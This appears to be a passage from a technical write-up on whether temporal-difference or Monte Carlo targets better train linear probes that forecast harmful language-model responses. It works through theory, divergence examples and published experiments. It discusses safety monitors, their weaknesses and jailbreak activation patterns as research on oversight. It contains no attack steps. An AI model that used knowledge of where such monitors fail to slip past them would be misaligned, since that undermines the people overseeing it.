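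Any advantage of TD must therefore come from different prefixes having similar activations. A linear probe has only a few thousand weights and cannot store a separate value for each prefix, so what it learns from one response changes its predictions for others. Monte Carlo training also benefits from this sharing. *Is Temporal Difference Learning the Gold Standard for Stitching in RL?* (2025) notes that trajectories never intersect outside small problems, and shows in experiments that Monte Carlo methods with function approximation can also combine pieces of different trajectories. Bootstrapping can improve on Monte Carlo training only if later prefixes resemble each other in ways that earlier ones do not.

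Jailbreaks are a plausible case where bootstrapping lowers error. A hundred prompts may each disguise the same request differently, but once the model starts to comply, the activations may look much alike. TD would then estimate the risk after that point from all the responses together and pass that estimate back to each prompt.

How well this works depends on whether the similar prefixes have similar values. Suppose all 100 prompts lead to openings with identical activations, and the chance of harm averages 0.5 but varies from prompt to prompt. TD gives every prompt the same pooled value. If the probe can tell the prompts apart, Monte Carlo gives each one the average of its own outcomes. When the chance of harm has a standard deviation of 0.05 across prompts, TD has the lower error up to about 100 responses per prompt. When the standard deviation is 0.2, TD has the lower error only up to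 about five.

Safety datasets often have only one or a few responses per prompt, which seems to favour TD. But the example overstates TD's advantage, because a real probe trained on Monte Carlo labels also shares information between similar prompts.

Greydanus and Olah (2019), in *The Paths Perspective on Value Learning*, illustrate the danger with a grid in which a long wall separates neighbouring squares. An estimator that averages over nearby squares mixes up the two sides. This causes errors in both Monte Carlo and TD training, but TD greatly amplifies them. The same could happen in a probe if two prompts led to responses whose openings looked the same to it, but harm followed one prompt with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.1. Both methods would give the shared opening a value of 0.5. Monte Carlo would still give the prompts their correct values of 0.9 and 0.1, while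 TD would give both of them 0.5.

### The fixed point of a linear probe

This kind of error remains even with unlimited data. With enough responses, Monte Carlo training with squared error reaches the best linear fit, meaning the linear function of the activations with the lowest mean squared error against V, averaged over the prefixes in the data.

Each round of TD training replaces the prediction at every prefix with the average prediction one step later, then fits a linear function to the result. Training stops at the TD fixed point, where a round returns the function it started with. If V is itself linear in the activations, V is that fixed point and both methods find it. Otherwise the two methods generally end up with different weights, and TD's weights have the higher mean squared error.

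*A Counterexample to Temporal Differences Learning* (Bertsekas, 1995) shows how much larger TD's error can be than Monte Carlo's. In one version of the example, a process counts down from state 50 to state 0 and the final step gives an outcome of 1, much like a 50-token response that the judge always labels harmful at the end. The correct value is 1 at every state, but the prediction has to be w × i, where i is the state's number and w is the learned weight. Monte Carlo gives w = 0.03, so its predictions fall from 1.49 at the start to 0.03 at the end, with a mean squared error of 0.24. TD gives w = 0.0008, so its prediction at the start is only 0.04 even though the outcome is certain, and its mean squared error is 0.96.

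A safety probe would avoid this particular failure because it has a constant term b, with which both methods fit the example perfectly. The constant also gives TD a useful property. When training has converged, the differences between targets and predictions add up to zero. With λ = 0, each target is the next prediction, so within a response nearly everything cancels and only the outcome minus the first prediction remains:

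Σ (y − V(1)) = 0

where the sum runs over responses. The probe's average score at the first prefix therefore equals the share of harmful responses in the training data. This holds with a sigmoid and cross-entropy as well. Monte Carlo training guarantees a match only on average over all prefixes. But TD's guarantee doesn't extend to individual prompts, as the pair with true values of 0.9 and 0.1 shows. TD gives both 0.5, which is correct on average and useless for telling them apart.

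There is a limit to how bad the fixed point can be when future costs are discounted. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy (1996), in *Analysis of Temporal-Difference Learning with Function Approximation*, prove that

error of TD ≤ (1 − λγ)/(1 − γ) × error of the best linear fit

Both errors are root-mean-square errors over the states, weighted by how often each one occurs. The factor takes these values:

| | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 | γ = 0.999 |
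|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 0 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| λ = 0.9 | 1.9 | 10.9 | 101 |
| λ = 0.99 | 1.1 | 2.0 | 11 |
| λ = 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

As γ approaches 1, the factor grows without limit for every λ below 1. The most natural definition of V is the expected harm score of the finished response, which has no discount (γ = 1), so the bound gives no guarantee for it. *Optimal oracle inequalities for solving projected fixed-point equations* (2020) notes that some methods achieve a guarantee with a factor of exactly 1 in ordinary estimation problems, but that this is impossible for equations of this type.

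The theorem concerns a process that never ends, but responses do end, which limits how far errors can build up. An average length of 500 tokens corresponds roughly to γ = 0.998, for which the factor is 500 with λ = 0. *Policy evaluation from a single path* (2022) shows that K-step targets have an effective discount of γ^K, so 25-token steps lower the discount to 0.95 and the factor to about 20.

These are worst cases, and a real probe may do much better. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy stress that their result is only a bound, though they think it strongly suggests that a higher λ gives more accurate values. They also cite many experiments in which a λ below 1 sped up learning. Bertsekas mentions a backgammon program that played better when trained with a small λ than with a large one.

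### Conditions that favour each target

With a few hundred judged responses, most of the probe's error probably comes from variance, so this is where TD targets could reduce error the most. They help only if the probe learns values late in a response more easily than early ones. This is plausible because, near the end, most of the harmful text is already there and the outcome is less random. With tens of thousands of judged responses, the variance is small, but the bias of the TD fixed point remains.

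*The surprising efficiency of temporal difference learning for rare event prediction* (Cheng and Weare, 2024) gives the best theoretical case for TD. To estimate a small probability V, such as that of a rare harm, with a fixed relative error, Monte Carlo often needs a number of trajectories proportional to 1/V. In the Markov chains it studies, this number can grow exponentially with the number of states, while the relative variance of least-squares TD grows at most as the cube of the number of states.

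Bootstrapping helps by dividing a rare event into steps that are not rare. Suppose harm requires four stages in a row, each with a probability of 0.1, so that V = 0.0001. Monte Carlo requires about a million responses to estimate V with a standard error of 10% of V. Estimating each stage separately takes about 3,600 observations per stage, or 14,400 in total, for the same precision. TD can also learn from fragments that cover only one stage, whereas Monte Carlo requires complete trajectories.

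For text, this requires data that start from the later stages, such as continuations of prefixes in which the model has already begun to comply, and activations that contain whatever determines the risk at each stage. Cheng and Weare work with a finite set of states that recur, so their result shows what is possible when both conditions hold, but a probe may not achieve it.

Longer responses increase both the variance that TD can remove and the bias that it can add. If the probe's fit falls 0.001 short of its target at every token of a certain kind of text, the shortfalls add up to 0.3 at the start of a 300-token response. With 20 sentence-level steps and the same error per step, the total is 0.02. Long responses are therefore a reason to use longer steps or a λ close to 1 rather than one-step targets between tokens.

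If the activations at one layer do not represent V well, Monte Carlo labels are the safer choice. *Adaptive Temporal-Difference Learning for Policy Evaluation with Per-State Uncertainty Estimates* attributes much of TD's bias to small local errors that bootstrapping amplifies, so it proposes an algorithm that switches between TD and Monte Carlo. TD is not clearly better with more flexible models either. *TD or not TD* (Amiranashvili, Dosovitskiy and colleagues, 2018) found that with deep networks, Monte Carlo training over a limited horizon performed no worse than TD, even when rewards were sparse or delayed.

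The single-token probes of Chrabąszcz and colleagues give scores that jump from token to token, which is some evidence that such probes fit V poorly. One-step targets would pass the probes' errors on to earlier prefixes, so a developer who wants to bootstrap should probably first pool activations over the tokens so far.

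## What experiments on language models show

Theory cannot settle whether bootstrapping helps a safety probe, because that depends on how well the probe learns the values of later prefixes. No published experiment appears to train the same linear safety probe on a frozen model with both kinds of target and compare the forecasts. The closest evidence comes from text classifiers, reward models, probes that forecast correct answers to math problems, and value models used in training reasoning models.

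### Classifying a text from its first few words

Maystre and colleagues ran the best-controlled comparison. They fine-tuned language models to predict a document's category after every token, using either the true label or the λ-return as the target. Both versions used the same architecture, documents and cross-entropy loss. They tuned the learning rate, training length and similar settings separately for each target, and for the λ-return they also tuned λ.

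The documents were medical abstracts (OHSUMED), posts to online discussion groups (NEWSGROUPS), film reviews (IMDB) and short news articles (AG-NEWS). The table shows the accuracy of a model with 125 million parameters, averaged over ten training runs. In each cell, the first figure is for Monte Carlo labels and the second for λ-returns.

| | Training texts | After 4 tokens | After 16 tokens | Full text |
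|---|---|---|---|---|
| OHSUMED (23 categories) | 11,520 | 30.5% → 33.7% | 65.5% → 68.3% | 81.1% → 81.8% |
| NEWSGROUPS (20) | 11,314 | 27.7% → 33.4% | 40.1% → 44.7% | 89.0% → 88.5% |
| IMDB (2) | 25,000 | 63.5% → 64.7% | 74.7% → 75.7% | 94.4% → 94.9% |
| AG-NEWS (4) | 120,000 | 80.0% → 81.4% | 92.6% → 93.0% | 94.8% → 95.0% |

The average gain from λ-returns was 2.9 points after 4 tokens, 2.2 after 16 and 0.2 on the full text. This pattern would fit λ-returns helping by reducing label noise, which is greatest at the start of a text. On OHSUMED, Maystre and colleagues also tried models with 350 million and 1.3 billion parameters, and found that Monte Carlo training needed a model about ten times as large to match the λ-return.

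The best values of λ were between 0.80 and 0.98, which is surprisingly low given how fast the outcome's weight decays. The best value for IMDB was 0.80, so in a review of median length (221 tokens), the true label has a weight of about 10^(−21) in the target at the fourth token. The λ-return still gave better predictions at that token, even though training lasted only two passes over the data.

Shared weights probably explain most of this. Sentiment is often visible throughout a review, so what the model learns about the word "wonderful" near the end also applies near the beginning. A language model's response can be harder to judge from its beginning, because a harmful answer may open with the same polite sentence as a harmless one.

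One baseline suggests that label noise does not fully explain why Monte Carlo training did badly. Maystre and colleagues trained separate models for 4-token and 16-token prefixes, using only true labels. On 16-token prefixes from NEWSGROUPS, the specialised model reached 47.3%, compared with 44.7% for the λ-return, so Monte Carlo training did badly there at least partly because a single model had to handle every prefix length. But the specialised models did worse than the λ-return in the other seven comparisons on short prefixes.

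Another experiment is closer to forecasting harm, because the outcome depends on text that a language model has not yet written. Maystre and colleagues used a model with 0.5 billion parameters to sample 32 solutions to each of 7,473 school mathematics problems from the GSM8K dataset, and kept one correct and one incorrect solution for each problem. They fine-tuned a copy of the model to predict, after every token, whether the solution would be correct. After only 8 tokens, the version trained on λ-returns had an AUROC of almost 0.70, well above that of the Monte Carlo version.

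Every problem has one solution of each kind, so the problem itself contains no information about the label, and the forecast has to come from the solution. This pairing makes the data a good test of whether a model can learn to forecast the label from the start of a response. However, the scores do not estimate how often the model solves a given problem, for the same reason that balanced safety data give the wrong value for a prompt.

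### Monte Carlo and TD terms in a reward model

A reward model scores how good a response is, usually so that a developer can train another language model to write responses with higher scores. It learns from pairs of responses to the same prompt in which a person or a language model has marked one as better. The standard loss is

−log σ(r(better) − r(worse))

where r is the score at the last token. Nothing in this loss determines the scores at earlier tokens. Nikulkov (2026), in *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, proposes a method called Temporally Coherent Reward Modeling, which adds two terms for each response:

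Monte Carlo term: Σ (r(k) − r(K))²

TD term: Σ (r(k) − r(k+1))²

Here r(k) is the score after token k and K is the last token. Training treats the later score in each term as fixed. The Monte Carlo target is the model's own score for the finished response, so it corresponds to a harm judge that is still being trained. The main experiments gave the TD term a weight of 0.1 and the Monte Carlo term a weight of 0.01.

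Nikulkov fine-tuned seven language models with one pass through about 70,000 preference pairs. He tested forecasting by scoring each response at its halfway point and measuring how often the better response scored higher (chance is 50%). He also trained most of the models with a λ-return (λ = 0.95), adapted from the method of Maystre and colleagues.

| Accuracy halfway through | Standard loss | With λ-return | With Monte Carlo and TD terms |
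|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 48.0% | 52.6% | 63.5% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 52.3% | 54.9% | 57.6% |
| Qwen3 4B | 50.4% | 64.5% | 78.1% |
| Qwen3 8B | 52.0% | 62.0% | 74.3% |
| Qwen3 14B | 60.1% | 86.3% | 88.7% |
| Qwen3 32B | 60.1% | – | 88.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51.1% | 71.7% | 84.7% |

Accuracy on complete responses stayed within a point of the standard model in every case. The gains at the halfway point are large, but they do not show that TD targets help, because the standard loss involves no training at all on incomplete responses. A fair comparison needs a model with only the Monte Carlo term. Nikulkov reports one in an appendix, for Llama 3.1 8B:

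| Added terms | Weight | Accuracy halfway through | Accuracy on complete responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 53.4% | 92.6% |
| TD only | 0.1 | 61.1% | 92.4% |
| TD only | 1 | 75.5% | 91.9% |
| TD only | 3 | 82.1% | 91.5% |
| TD only | 10 | 76.7% | 87.3% |
| Monte Carlo only | 0.01 | 77.9% | 92.7% |
| Monte Carlo only | 0.03 | 80.3% | 92.0% |
| Monte Carlo only | 0.1 | 66.8% | 88.3% |
| Both | 0.1 (TD), 0.01 (Monte Carlo) | 84.7% | 92.5% |

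With the best weight, either term alone raises the halfway accuracy to just over 80%. The Monte Carlo term lowers accuracy on complete responses slightly less than the TD term does. Using both works best. Adding the TD term to a Monte Carlo term with a weight of 0.01 raises the halfway accuracy from 77.9% to 84.7% and lowers accuracy on complete responses by 0.2 points. This is the best evidence from language models that a mixture can beat Monte Carlo targets.

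The size of the advantage is uncertain, though. The results come from one model and vary irregularly with the weight, so differences of a few points may be noise. The appendix also contains a discrepancy. Nikulkov writes that accuracy on complete responses falls faster when training does not hold the Monte Carlo target fixed, but the published numbers show the opposite for every weight from 0.03 upwards. Two of the tables may have swapped labels, in which case the best Monte Carlo result is 82.0% halfway through and 92.3% on complete responses, and the mixture is ahead by less than three points.

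The TD results also show that smooth scores can be uninformative. With a weight of 0.1, the mean squared change in score between adjacent tokens fell from 7.98 to 0.05, but the halfway accuracy rose only from 53.4% to 61.1%. The model had learned to give neighbouring tokens similar scores well before those scores predicted much about the finished response, so a developer who trains a probe with TD targets could easily mistake smooth scores for accurate predictions.

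Slow learning is one likely reason the TD term needs a weight about 100 times that of the Monte Carlo term. In a single pass over the data, information about the final score has little time to spread back through hundreds of tokens. The TD term is also smaller because neighbouring scores differ by less than distant ones. Slow learning may also have hurt the λ-return. When λ is 0.95, the final score has a weight of only 0.00003 in the target halfway through a 400-token response. But Nikulkov gave the λ-return a weight of 0.1, which was far too low for the TD term on its own, so a higher weight might have narrowed the gap.

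Safety forecasts may be harder than these results suggest. On a dataset of preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness, the combined method's accuracy halfway through a response was 66.1% when trained on that dataset and 58.0% when trained on the general preference data from the main experiments. Accuracy on complete responses was also low, at 72.5% and 62.6% respectively. Much of the difficulty is therefore in predicting these preferences even from a complete response.

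### Probes on frozen activations

Xu and colleagues' probe is closer to a safety probe because it reads the activations of a frozen language model. It has one hidden layer of 1,024 units and predicts whether the model will answer a question correctly. They train it with one-step TD targets and a discount of 0.99999 per token, then keep only the inputs with the largest weights, which they call value neurons.

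Researchers compared a probe trained with temporal-difference (TD) targets to another group's linear probe, which learns from observed outcomes. Both probes made their predictions before the language model had written any of its answer. Across four language models and two datasets, the TD-trained probe had an average AUROC of 0.67, compared with 0.60 for the linear probe, and it scored higher in all eight combinations of model and dataset.

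This comparison is weak evidence about the targets, because the probes also differ in architecture, in the layers they read and in how their inputs are selected. Xu and colleagues report the TD-trained probe at its best level of pruning, which overstates its performance if they chose that level on the test data. The linear probe was also a weak baseline. Question length alone had an average AUROC of 0.62.

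An appendix to the first version of the paper compares two probes that differ only in their training target. Xu and colleagues trained one with TD targets and the other on the final reward, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. For each probe, they then set the activations of the 1% of neurons with the largest probe weights to zero and measured the language model's accuracy on problems from the MATH500 dataset. With no neurons zeroed, its accuracy was 75.2%.

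| Layer | TD-trained probe | Probe trained on final reward | Random neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37.0% | 74.8% | 77.0% |
| 3 | 13.6% | 69.0% | 73.4% |
| 4 | 29.4% | 53.6% | 73.8% |
| 5 | 1.2% | 68.2% | 74.4% |
| Average | 20.3% | 66.4% | 74.6% |

The difference is very large, but it shows how much the language model relies on these neurons, and a probe can forecast accurately without using the neurons the model needs most. Disabling a neuron that keeps the model's text coherent would cause a collapse like the one in layer 5, even if the neuron contained little information about whether a particular answer will be correct. In a later version of the paper, Xu and colleagues list large activations and the probe's stability across responses as possible confounds they have not resolved.

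It is also unclear whether the probe trained on the final reward learned from every token or only from the last one. If it learned only from the last token, the experiment cannot separate the effect of TD targets from that of training on incomplete answers. A direct test would compare both probes' AUROC and cross-entropy at the same early prefixes, but the appendix reports neither measure.

The training data would have suited such a test. Xu and colleagues sampled one response to each of the 500 problems in MATH500 and used 80% of them for training. That gives a probe about 400 outcomes to learn from, which is in the range where label noise should matter most. But the remaining 100 problems are a small test set. With an AUROC near 0.70, the standard error would be about 0.05, so detecting a modest difference would require more problems or several responses to each.

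*ForeSight* (2026) trains a probe to predict whether a response will be harmful, using the activations after its first token. An external evaluator labels the complete response, so these are Monte Carlo labels for a single early prefix.

*Agent MechSuits* (2026) applies linear probes to agents that carry out tasks by running commands on a computer. One version is trained to flag danger one step ahead, using the label of a critical harmful step as the target for the step just before it. Replacing that label with the probe's own prediction at the next step would make it a TD target, and the two targets could be compared on the same dataset.

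Such a comparison would also need a fair way to choose the layer. *TRACE* (2026) trains a logistic regression on each layer's activations at the last token of a response and selects the layer that best separates harmful responses from safe ones. This suits detection, but a different layer might represent the value better at early prefixes. If a developer tuned the layer for only one of the two targets, any difference in results could be due to the layer as much as the target.

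### Value models for long reasoning

Value models for reasoning are usually trained with λ = 1, which counts in favour of Monte Carlo targets. But the experiments by Yuan and colleagues on competition mathematics support this choice less directly than they first appear to.

Yuan and colleagues' headline result is an increase from 5.6 to 49.0 on the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), but the lower score comes from a run with a limit of about 8,000 tokens and the higher one from a run with about 16,000. At the shorter limit, their full method scored 41.9. That is still far above ordinary PPO, and also above the 35.8 of GRPO, which has no value model and instead compares each response with others to the same prompt.

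When Yuan and colleagues stopped using separate values of λ for the value model and the language model, the AIME score fell from 41.9 to 29.4. This is direct evidence for Monte Carlo value targets if the second run used λ = 0.95 for both models. But three of the four scores they report for that run (29.4 and 66.7 on AIME and 46.9 on a science test) are identical to those of a run that used λ = 1 for both. If these are the same run, the fall shows that λ = 1 is a bad setting for updating the language model and provides no evidence about the value model.

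The experiments do not isolate the effect of the value target. They also measure how well the language model solves problems after training, not how accurate the value estimates are. *VAPO* makes a matching recommendation but comes from the same company, so its support is not fully independent.

One stage of the method resembles training a safety probe. Before reinforcement learning begins, Yuan and colleagues freeze the language model, sample responses from it and train the value model on their outcomes. They compared 50, 100 and 150 steps of this training, each followed by 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and the AIME scores were 20.6, 30.1 and 25.1. They suggest that the value model overfits if this stage lasts too long. That fits the concern that Monte Carlo labels encourage memorisation, although the test has only a few dozen problems, so the drop from 30.1 to 25.1 could be chance.

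This stage is meant to correct the value model's poor initialisation. Researchers usually initialise the value model from a reward model, which has learned to score only complete responses. Yuan and colleagues found that such a model gives early prefixes low scores because they are incomplete. Each additional token then seems to improve the response, and the early tokens get the most credit. In their runs, this caused the language model to write shorter and shorter answers until its performance collapsed.

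Nikulkov found that a value model initialised from a standard reward model needed 20 to 30 training steps to become accurate, whereas one initialised from his combined method was accurate immediately. When he used the combined model as the value model without further training, peak memory use fell by 27% and the time per step by 19%, and the resulting language model had similar validation scores. The value estimates therefore remained useful as the language model changed, at least over one short training run.

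A detector trained on complete responses is a poor starting point for training a safety probe with TD targets. It may give early prefixes low scores only because nothing harmful has appeared yet, and the TD targets would initially pass these low scores back to even earlier prefixes. Training on Monte Carlo labels at every prefix first, then lowering λ, would avoid this.

### Length, labels and fine-tuning

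All of these results support training on incomplete responses, whichever target a developer chooses. When Maystre and colleagues trained only on full texts, accuracy after 4 tokens on NEWSGROUPS was 6.5%, compared with 27.7% for Monte Carlo labels at every token. That difference is nearly four times the further gain from λ-returns. The choice between Monte Carlo and TD targets is harder, because the experiments differ in several ways at once:

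| | What training changed | Outcomes | Length in tokens | Favoured target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maystre and colleagues, text classification | Whole model | 11,314 to 120,000 | Medians of 51 to 373 | λ = 0.80 to 0.98 |
| Nikulkov | Whole model | About 70,000 pairs | Up to 1,024 | Monte Carlo and TD together |
| Xu and colleagues, MATH500 | Small probe | About 400 | Up to 16,000 | TD, by an indirect measure |
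| Yuan and colleagues | Whole model | New responses each round | Up to about 16,000 | λ = 1, without a separate test |

Response length does not fully explain which λ works best, though it is the most obvious reason that λ = 1 was preferred in reasoning. News articles were by far the shortest texts in the classification datasets, yet their best λ was 0.90, higher than the 0.80 for film reviews. Maystre and colleagues chose λ by accuracy on full texts, so these values may not be the best ones for early prefixes.

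TD targets may help more when labels are scarce. After 4 tokens, the λ-return gained 3.2 and 5.7 points on the two datasets with about 11,000 texts, and 1.2 and 1.4 points on the two larger ones. But the smaller datasets also have many more categories, which leaves fewer examples of each and makes the task harder. Training on random subsets of a single dataset would separate these effects. In Nikulkov's experiments, the TD term seemed to help even with about 70,000 pairs, so a large dataset does not necessarily remove the benefit when training adjusts billions of weights.

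The most important difference from safety probes is probably that the classifier was fine-tuned. With 125 million parameters, it can memorise much of a dataset of 11,000 texts, and Maystre and colleagues observed informally that λ-returns made it less prone to overfitting. A linear classifier on the same activations would have fewer than 18,000 weights, even with 23 categories. It could still overfit, but bootstrapping would have less variance to remove.

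Fine-tuning also reduces the bias that bootstrapping can add, because the model's activations can change until the output layer predicts later values well. Training a probe on a frozen model leaves the activations fixed. The gains in fine-tuned models are therefore more likely to overstate than understate how much TD targets would help a linear safety probe.

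## When bootstrapped training diverges

Monte Carlo training of a linear probe is ordinary regression, which converges if the step size is small enough. In bootstrapped training, each update also moves the targets. Under some conditions the targets move away faster than the predictions approach them, and the weights grow without limit. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) says this happens because bootstrapping methods typically do not minimise a fixed objective.

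Training can diverge when it combines function approximation, bootstrapping and off-policy data, which reinforcement-learning researchers call the deadly triad. The best-known examples of divergence use a linear function of fixed inputs, and a linear probe on a frozen model's activations is also such a function. A probe always uses function approximation, so its stability depends on how much it bootstraps and which prefixes it is trained on.

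### Two prefixes and one weight

Suppose a response has two prefixes, and the probe reads a single activation that is 1 at the first prefix and 2 at the second. With one weight w and no constant term, it predicts w and 2w. The response always turns out harmless, so the correct weight is 0.

If training uses only the first prefix, the TD target is 2w. With a step size of 0.1 and no discount, one update changes the weight to

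w + 0.1 × (2w − w) × 1 = 1.1w

Any increase in w raises the target twice as much as it raises the prediction. After 50 updates, w is 117 times its starting value. A smaller step size only slows the growth.

The second prefix provides the missing correction. Its target is the outcome, 0, so its update gives

w + 0.1 × (0 − 2w) × 2 = 0.6w

One pass over both prefixes multiplies w by 1.1 × 0.6 = 0.66, so after 50 passes w is less than a billionth of its starting value. With very small steps, w grows only if training uses the first prefix more than four times as often as the second. Adding a constant term raises this threshold to five.

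*An Emphatic Approach to the Problem of Off-policy Temporal-Difference Learning* (Sutton, Mahmood and White, 2015) uses the same pair of states to explain why on-policy training is safe. A process that enters a state with a high prediction also has to leave it, and the transition out corrects the prediction if it was too high. Off-policy training can repeatedly use the transition into the state and skip the transition out.

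### Baird's counterexample and the on-policy guarantee

Training can diverge even if it uses every state equally often. Baird showed this in 1995 with an example that *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) summarises. Five outer states all lead to one inner state, which leads back to itself. Every reward is 0, so the correct value of every state is 0, which a linear function can represent with all weights at 0.

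Each outer state's prediction is a shared weight plus twice its own weight, and the inner state's prediction is twice the shared weight plus its own weight. Suppose the inner state's own weight is 10, all other weights are 1, and the discount factor is 0.99. The predictions are 3 for the outer states and 12 for the inner state, and every target is 0.99 × 12 = 11.88. Updates from the five outer states raise the shared weight in proportion to 5 × 8.88 = 44.4, while the update from the inner state lowers it in proportion to 2 × 0.12 = 0.24.

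Under the policy being evaluated, the process would spend nearly all its time in the inner state, so the small corrections would add up. Sampling the states equally instead gives five-sixths of the updates to the outer states, and the weights grow without limit.

Tsitsiklis and Van Roy prove that linear TD training converges for every λ if the states come from a single endless run of the process, the inputs are not redundant, and the step sizes shrink on a suitable schedule. They also warn that for any other sampling distribution, there is some process and some set of inputs for which one-step TD training diverges.

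*Convergence of off-policy TD(0) with linear function approximation for reversible Markov chains* (2025) proves that one-step training does converge off-policy when the process looks the same whether it runs forwards or backwards. This result does not apply to text, because a response never returns to a shorter prefix.

A safety probe's data also differ from an endless run, because a developer usually has a fixed set of finished responses, perhaps from several models and with extra harmful examples. The developer can check directly whether training on that set is stable.

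### Why complete responses are safe

As before, let x(t) be the activation vector at prefix t with a 1 appended, and let G w = c be the equations that the weights satisfy when TD training stops. Let d be the difference between the current weights and a solution. The average TD update changes d to

d − αGd

so for a small enough step size α, d shrinks whenever d · Gd is positive.

Write u(t) = d · x(t) for the difference that d makes to the probe's output at prefix t, and set u to zero after the end of the response. For one response,

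d · Gd = Σ u(t)(u(t) − u(t+1))

Any two numbers satisfy a(a − b) = ½a² − ½b² + ½(a − b)². When we apply this to every term of the sum, the squares of neighbouring outputs cancel, which leaves

Σ u(t)(u(t) − u(t+1)) = ½u(1)² + ½Σ(u(t) − u(t+1))²

The right-hand side is a sum of squares, so it is never negative. It is zero only if the probe's outputs match the solution at every prefix. In the two-prefix example, u is w at the first prefix and 2w at the second, and both sides equal 3w².

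The sum over many responses is also nonnegative, and the derivation doesn't depend on which model wrote the text. Linear TD training with a small step size is therefore stable on any collection of complete responses, provided that all prefixes within a response have equal weight. The developer can still weight responses differently, for example to balance harmful and harmless ones. The judge's labels don't affect stability because they appear only in c. The same algebra works for n-step targets, and therefore for every λ, with or without a discount.

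Liu and Olshevsky (2020), in *Temporal Difference Learning as Gradient Splitting*, prove a closely related result for on-policy data from an endless process. The average TD update is generally not the gradient of any function. However, they show that it makes the same kind of progress towards the solution as gradient descent on

(1 − γ) × mean squared difference + γ × ½ mean squared change in the difference

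where "difference" means the gap between the current predictions and those at the TD solution. Without a discount, only the second term remains, so nothing would correct an error that is the same in every state. A response avoids this problem because it ends with a verdict.

For stored data, *Concentration bounds for temporal difference learning with linear function approximation* (2013) requires the matrix corresponding to G to be positive definite, meaning that d · Gd is positive for every nonzero d. It mentions a version of LSTD that follows a stored trajectory as one way to meet this requirement, and leaves finding others to future work.

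### What breaks the guarantee

Now suppose prefix t has weight m(t) in the loss. The sum becomes

½m(1)u(1)² + ½Σ(m(t) − m(t−1))u(t)² + ½Σm(t)(u(t) − u(t+1))²

where the first sum starts at t = 2. Weights that stay constant or rise during the response are safe, but falling weights can make the total negative. This is a special case of a condition that Sutton and colleagues use, which is that each state should have at least as much weight as flows into it from earlier states.

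If the weights fall by the same proportion at every step of a 500-token response, a total decline of more than about 2% is enough to make training diverge for some set of activations. Training on real activations may stay stable under a much larger decline, but a developer would have to check.

**Dropped positions.** Training only on the first 100 tokens of each response, where warnings are most useful, recreates the two-prefix problem if the target at token 100 is the probe's prediction at token 101 and training never corrects that prediction. Leaving out the beginning of a response is safe. Keeping only every tenth prefix is also safe, as long as each target comes from the next prefix kept. Random minibatches of tokens are fine if every token is equally likely to appear.

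Cunningham and colleagues train their detector with a loss that gives more weight to tokens with higher scores. Combined with TD targets, this loss would violate the condition whenever the score falls during a response. Giving extra weight to early tokens always violates it.

A developer may want to estimate values for the current model using responses from an older one. Importance weighting multiplies each update by the current model's probability for the next token, divided by the older model's probability for that token. This corrects the average target at each prefix, but prefixes still appear as often as they did in the older model's responses.

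Sutton and colleagues show that this can diverge. In their example, the two states again have activations 1 and 2. In the data, either state is equally likely to come next, while the policy being evaluated always moves to the second. The importance weight is therefore 2 for moves to the second state and 0 for moves to the first. With w = 10, a step size of 0.1 and a discount factor of 0.9, a move from the first state to the second adds 1.6 to w, and a move from the second state to itself subtracts 0.8. These two moves are equally common, so w keeps growing.

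Weighting every prefix by the product of the ratios over its whole response would restore the guarantee and estimate the right value. But this weight is extremely noisy. If the logarithm of each token's ratio varies independently with a standard deviation of 0.1, weighted 300-token responses provide about as much information as one-twentieth as many unweighted ones. With a standard deviation of 0.2, the fraction is about 1 in 160,000.

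**Fresh next tokens.** Another way to save compute is to take the older model's prefixes, sample one next token from the current model at each, and use the probe's prediction after that token as the target. The probe then gets targets from the new prefixes but is never trained on them. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy use this sampling scheme in their counterexample. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) describes a method for estimating economic choices that has the same mismatch, because its targets follow a fixed reference action while its data follow the choices people made. Completing each new response and training on all the prefixes it adds would be safe, but the developer would then have done the work needed for a Monte Carlo label anyway.

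A maximum backup sets the target to the highest prediction among several possible next turns, so the chain of targets changes as the weights change. In *The Divergence of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms with Value-Iteration and Function Approximation*, Fairbank and Alonso construct examples that diverge under this kind of greedy choice. The derivation above extends to a stored tree of conversations in which every turn has equal weight and every branch ends in a judged outcome. The guarantee fails if the maximum includes candidate messages that the developer scored with the probe but never trained it on.

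### Stable training on another model's responses

A probe can train stably and still make wrong predictions for the model it monitors. Suppose a developer runs Mistral-7B's responses to Kapoor and colleagues' harmful requests through Llama-3.1-8B and trains a probe on Llama's activations. TD training on complete responses will be stable, but the probe will predict Mistral's risk, which is about 100 times Llama's.

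Monte Carlo training on the same responses also has this problem. Of the remedies for divergence, only those that also reweight the data towards the right policy solve it. In Jao and Lampinen's transfer experiments, bootstrapping on the small model's complete conversations would also have been stable but would still have estimated the small model's value.

The distinction matters when a probe performs badly on a new model. If the probe's weights and predictions settled during training, changing the step size or target copy will not help, and the developer needs responses from the new model.

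### Comparing the remedies

A developer with complete responses can usually avoid divergence for free by weighting all prefixes within each response equally. Other remedies are useful when that is impossible, for instance because long responses were cut off before storage. The following table applies them to the two-prefix example when training uses only the first prefix:

| Remedy | Effect on the example | Main drawback |
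|---|---|---|
| Two-step targets | Converges | More variance |
| λ above 0.5 | Converges | More variance |
| Target copy, replaced every 50 updates | w doubles every 50 updates | Only slows divergence here |
| Penalty on large weights | Converges if the penalty is strong enough | Shrinks predictions |
| Gradient TD | Converges | A second set of weights and step size |
| Emphatic TD | No help without the second prefix | Late prefixes dominate |
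| LSTD | Gives w = 0 immediately | Can be very inaccurate off-policy |

Targets that span more steps or use a higher λ help because they rely less on the probe's own predictions. In the example, the two-step target is the judged outcome, so the update is ordinary regression. With λ = 1, the target is the judged outcome at every prefix, and no choice of data can make training diverge. Both remedies require the outcome or a later prediction, so they cannot help with responses for which the developer stored neither.

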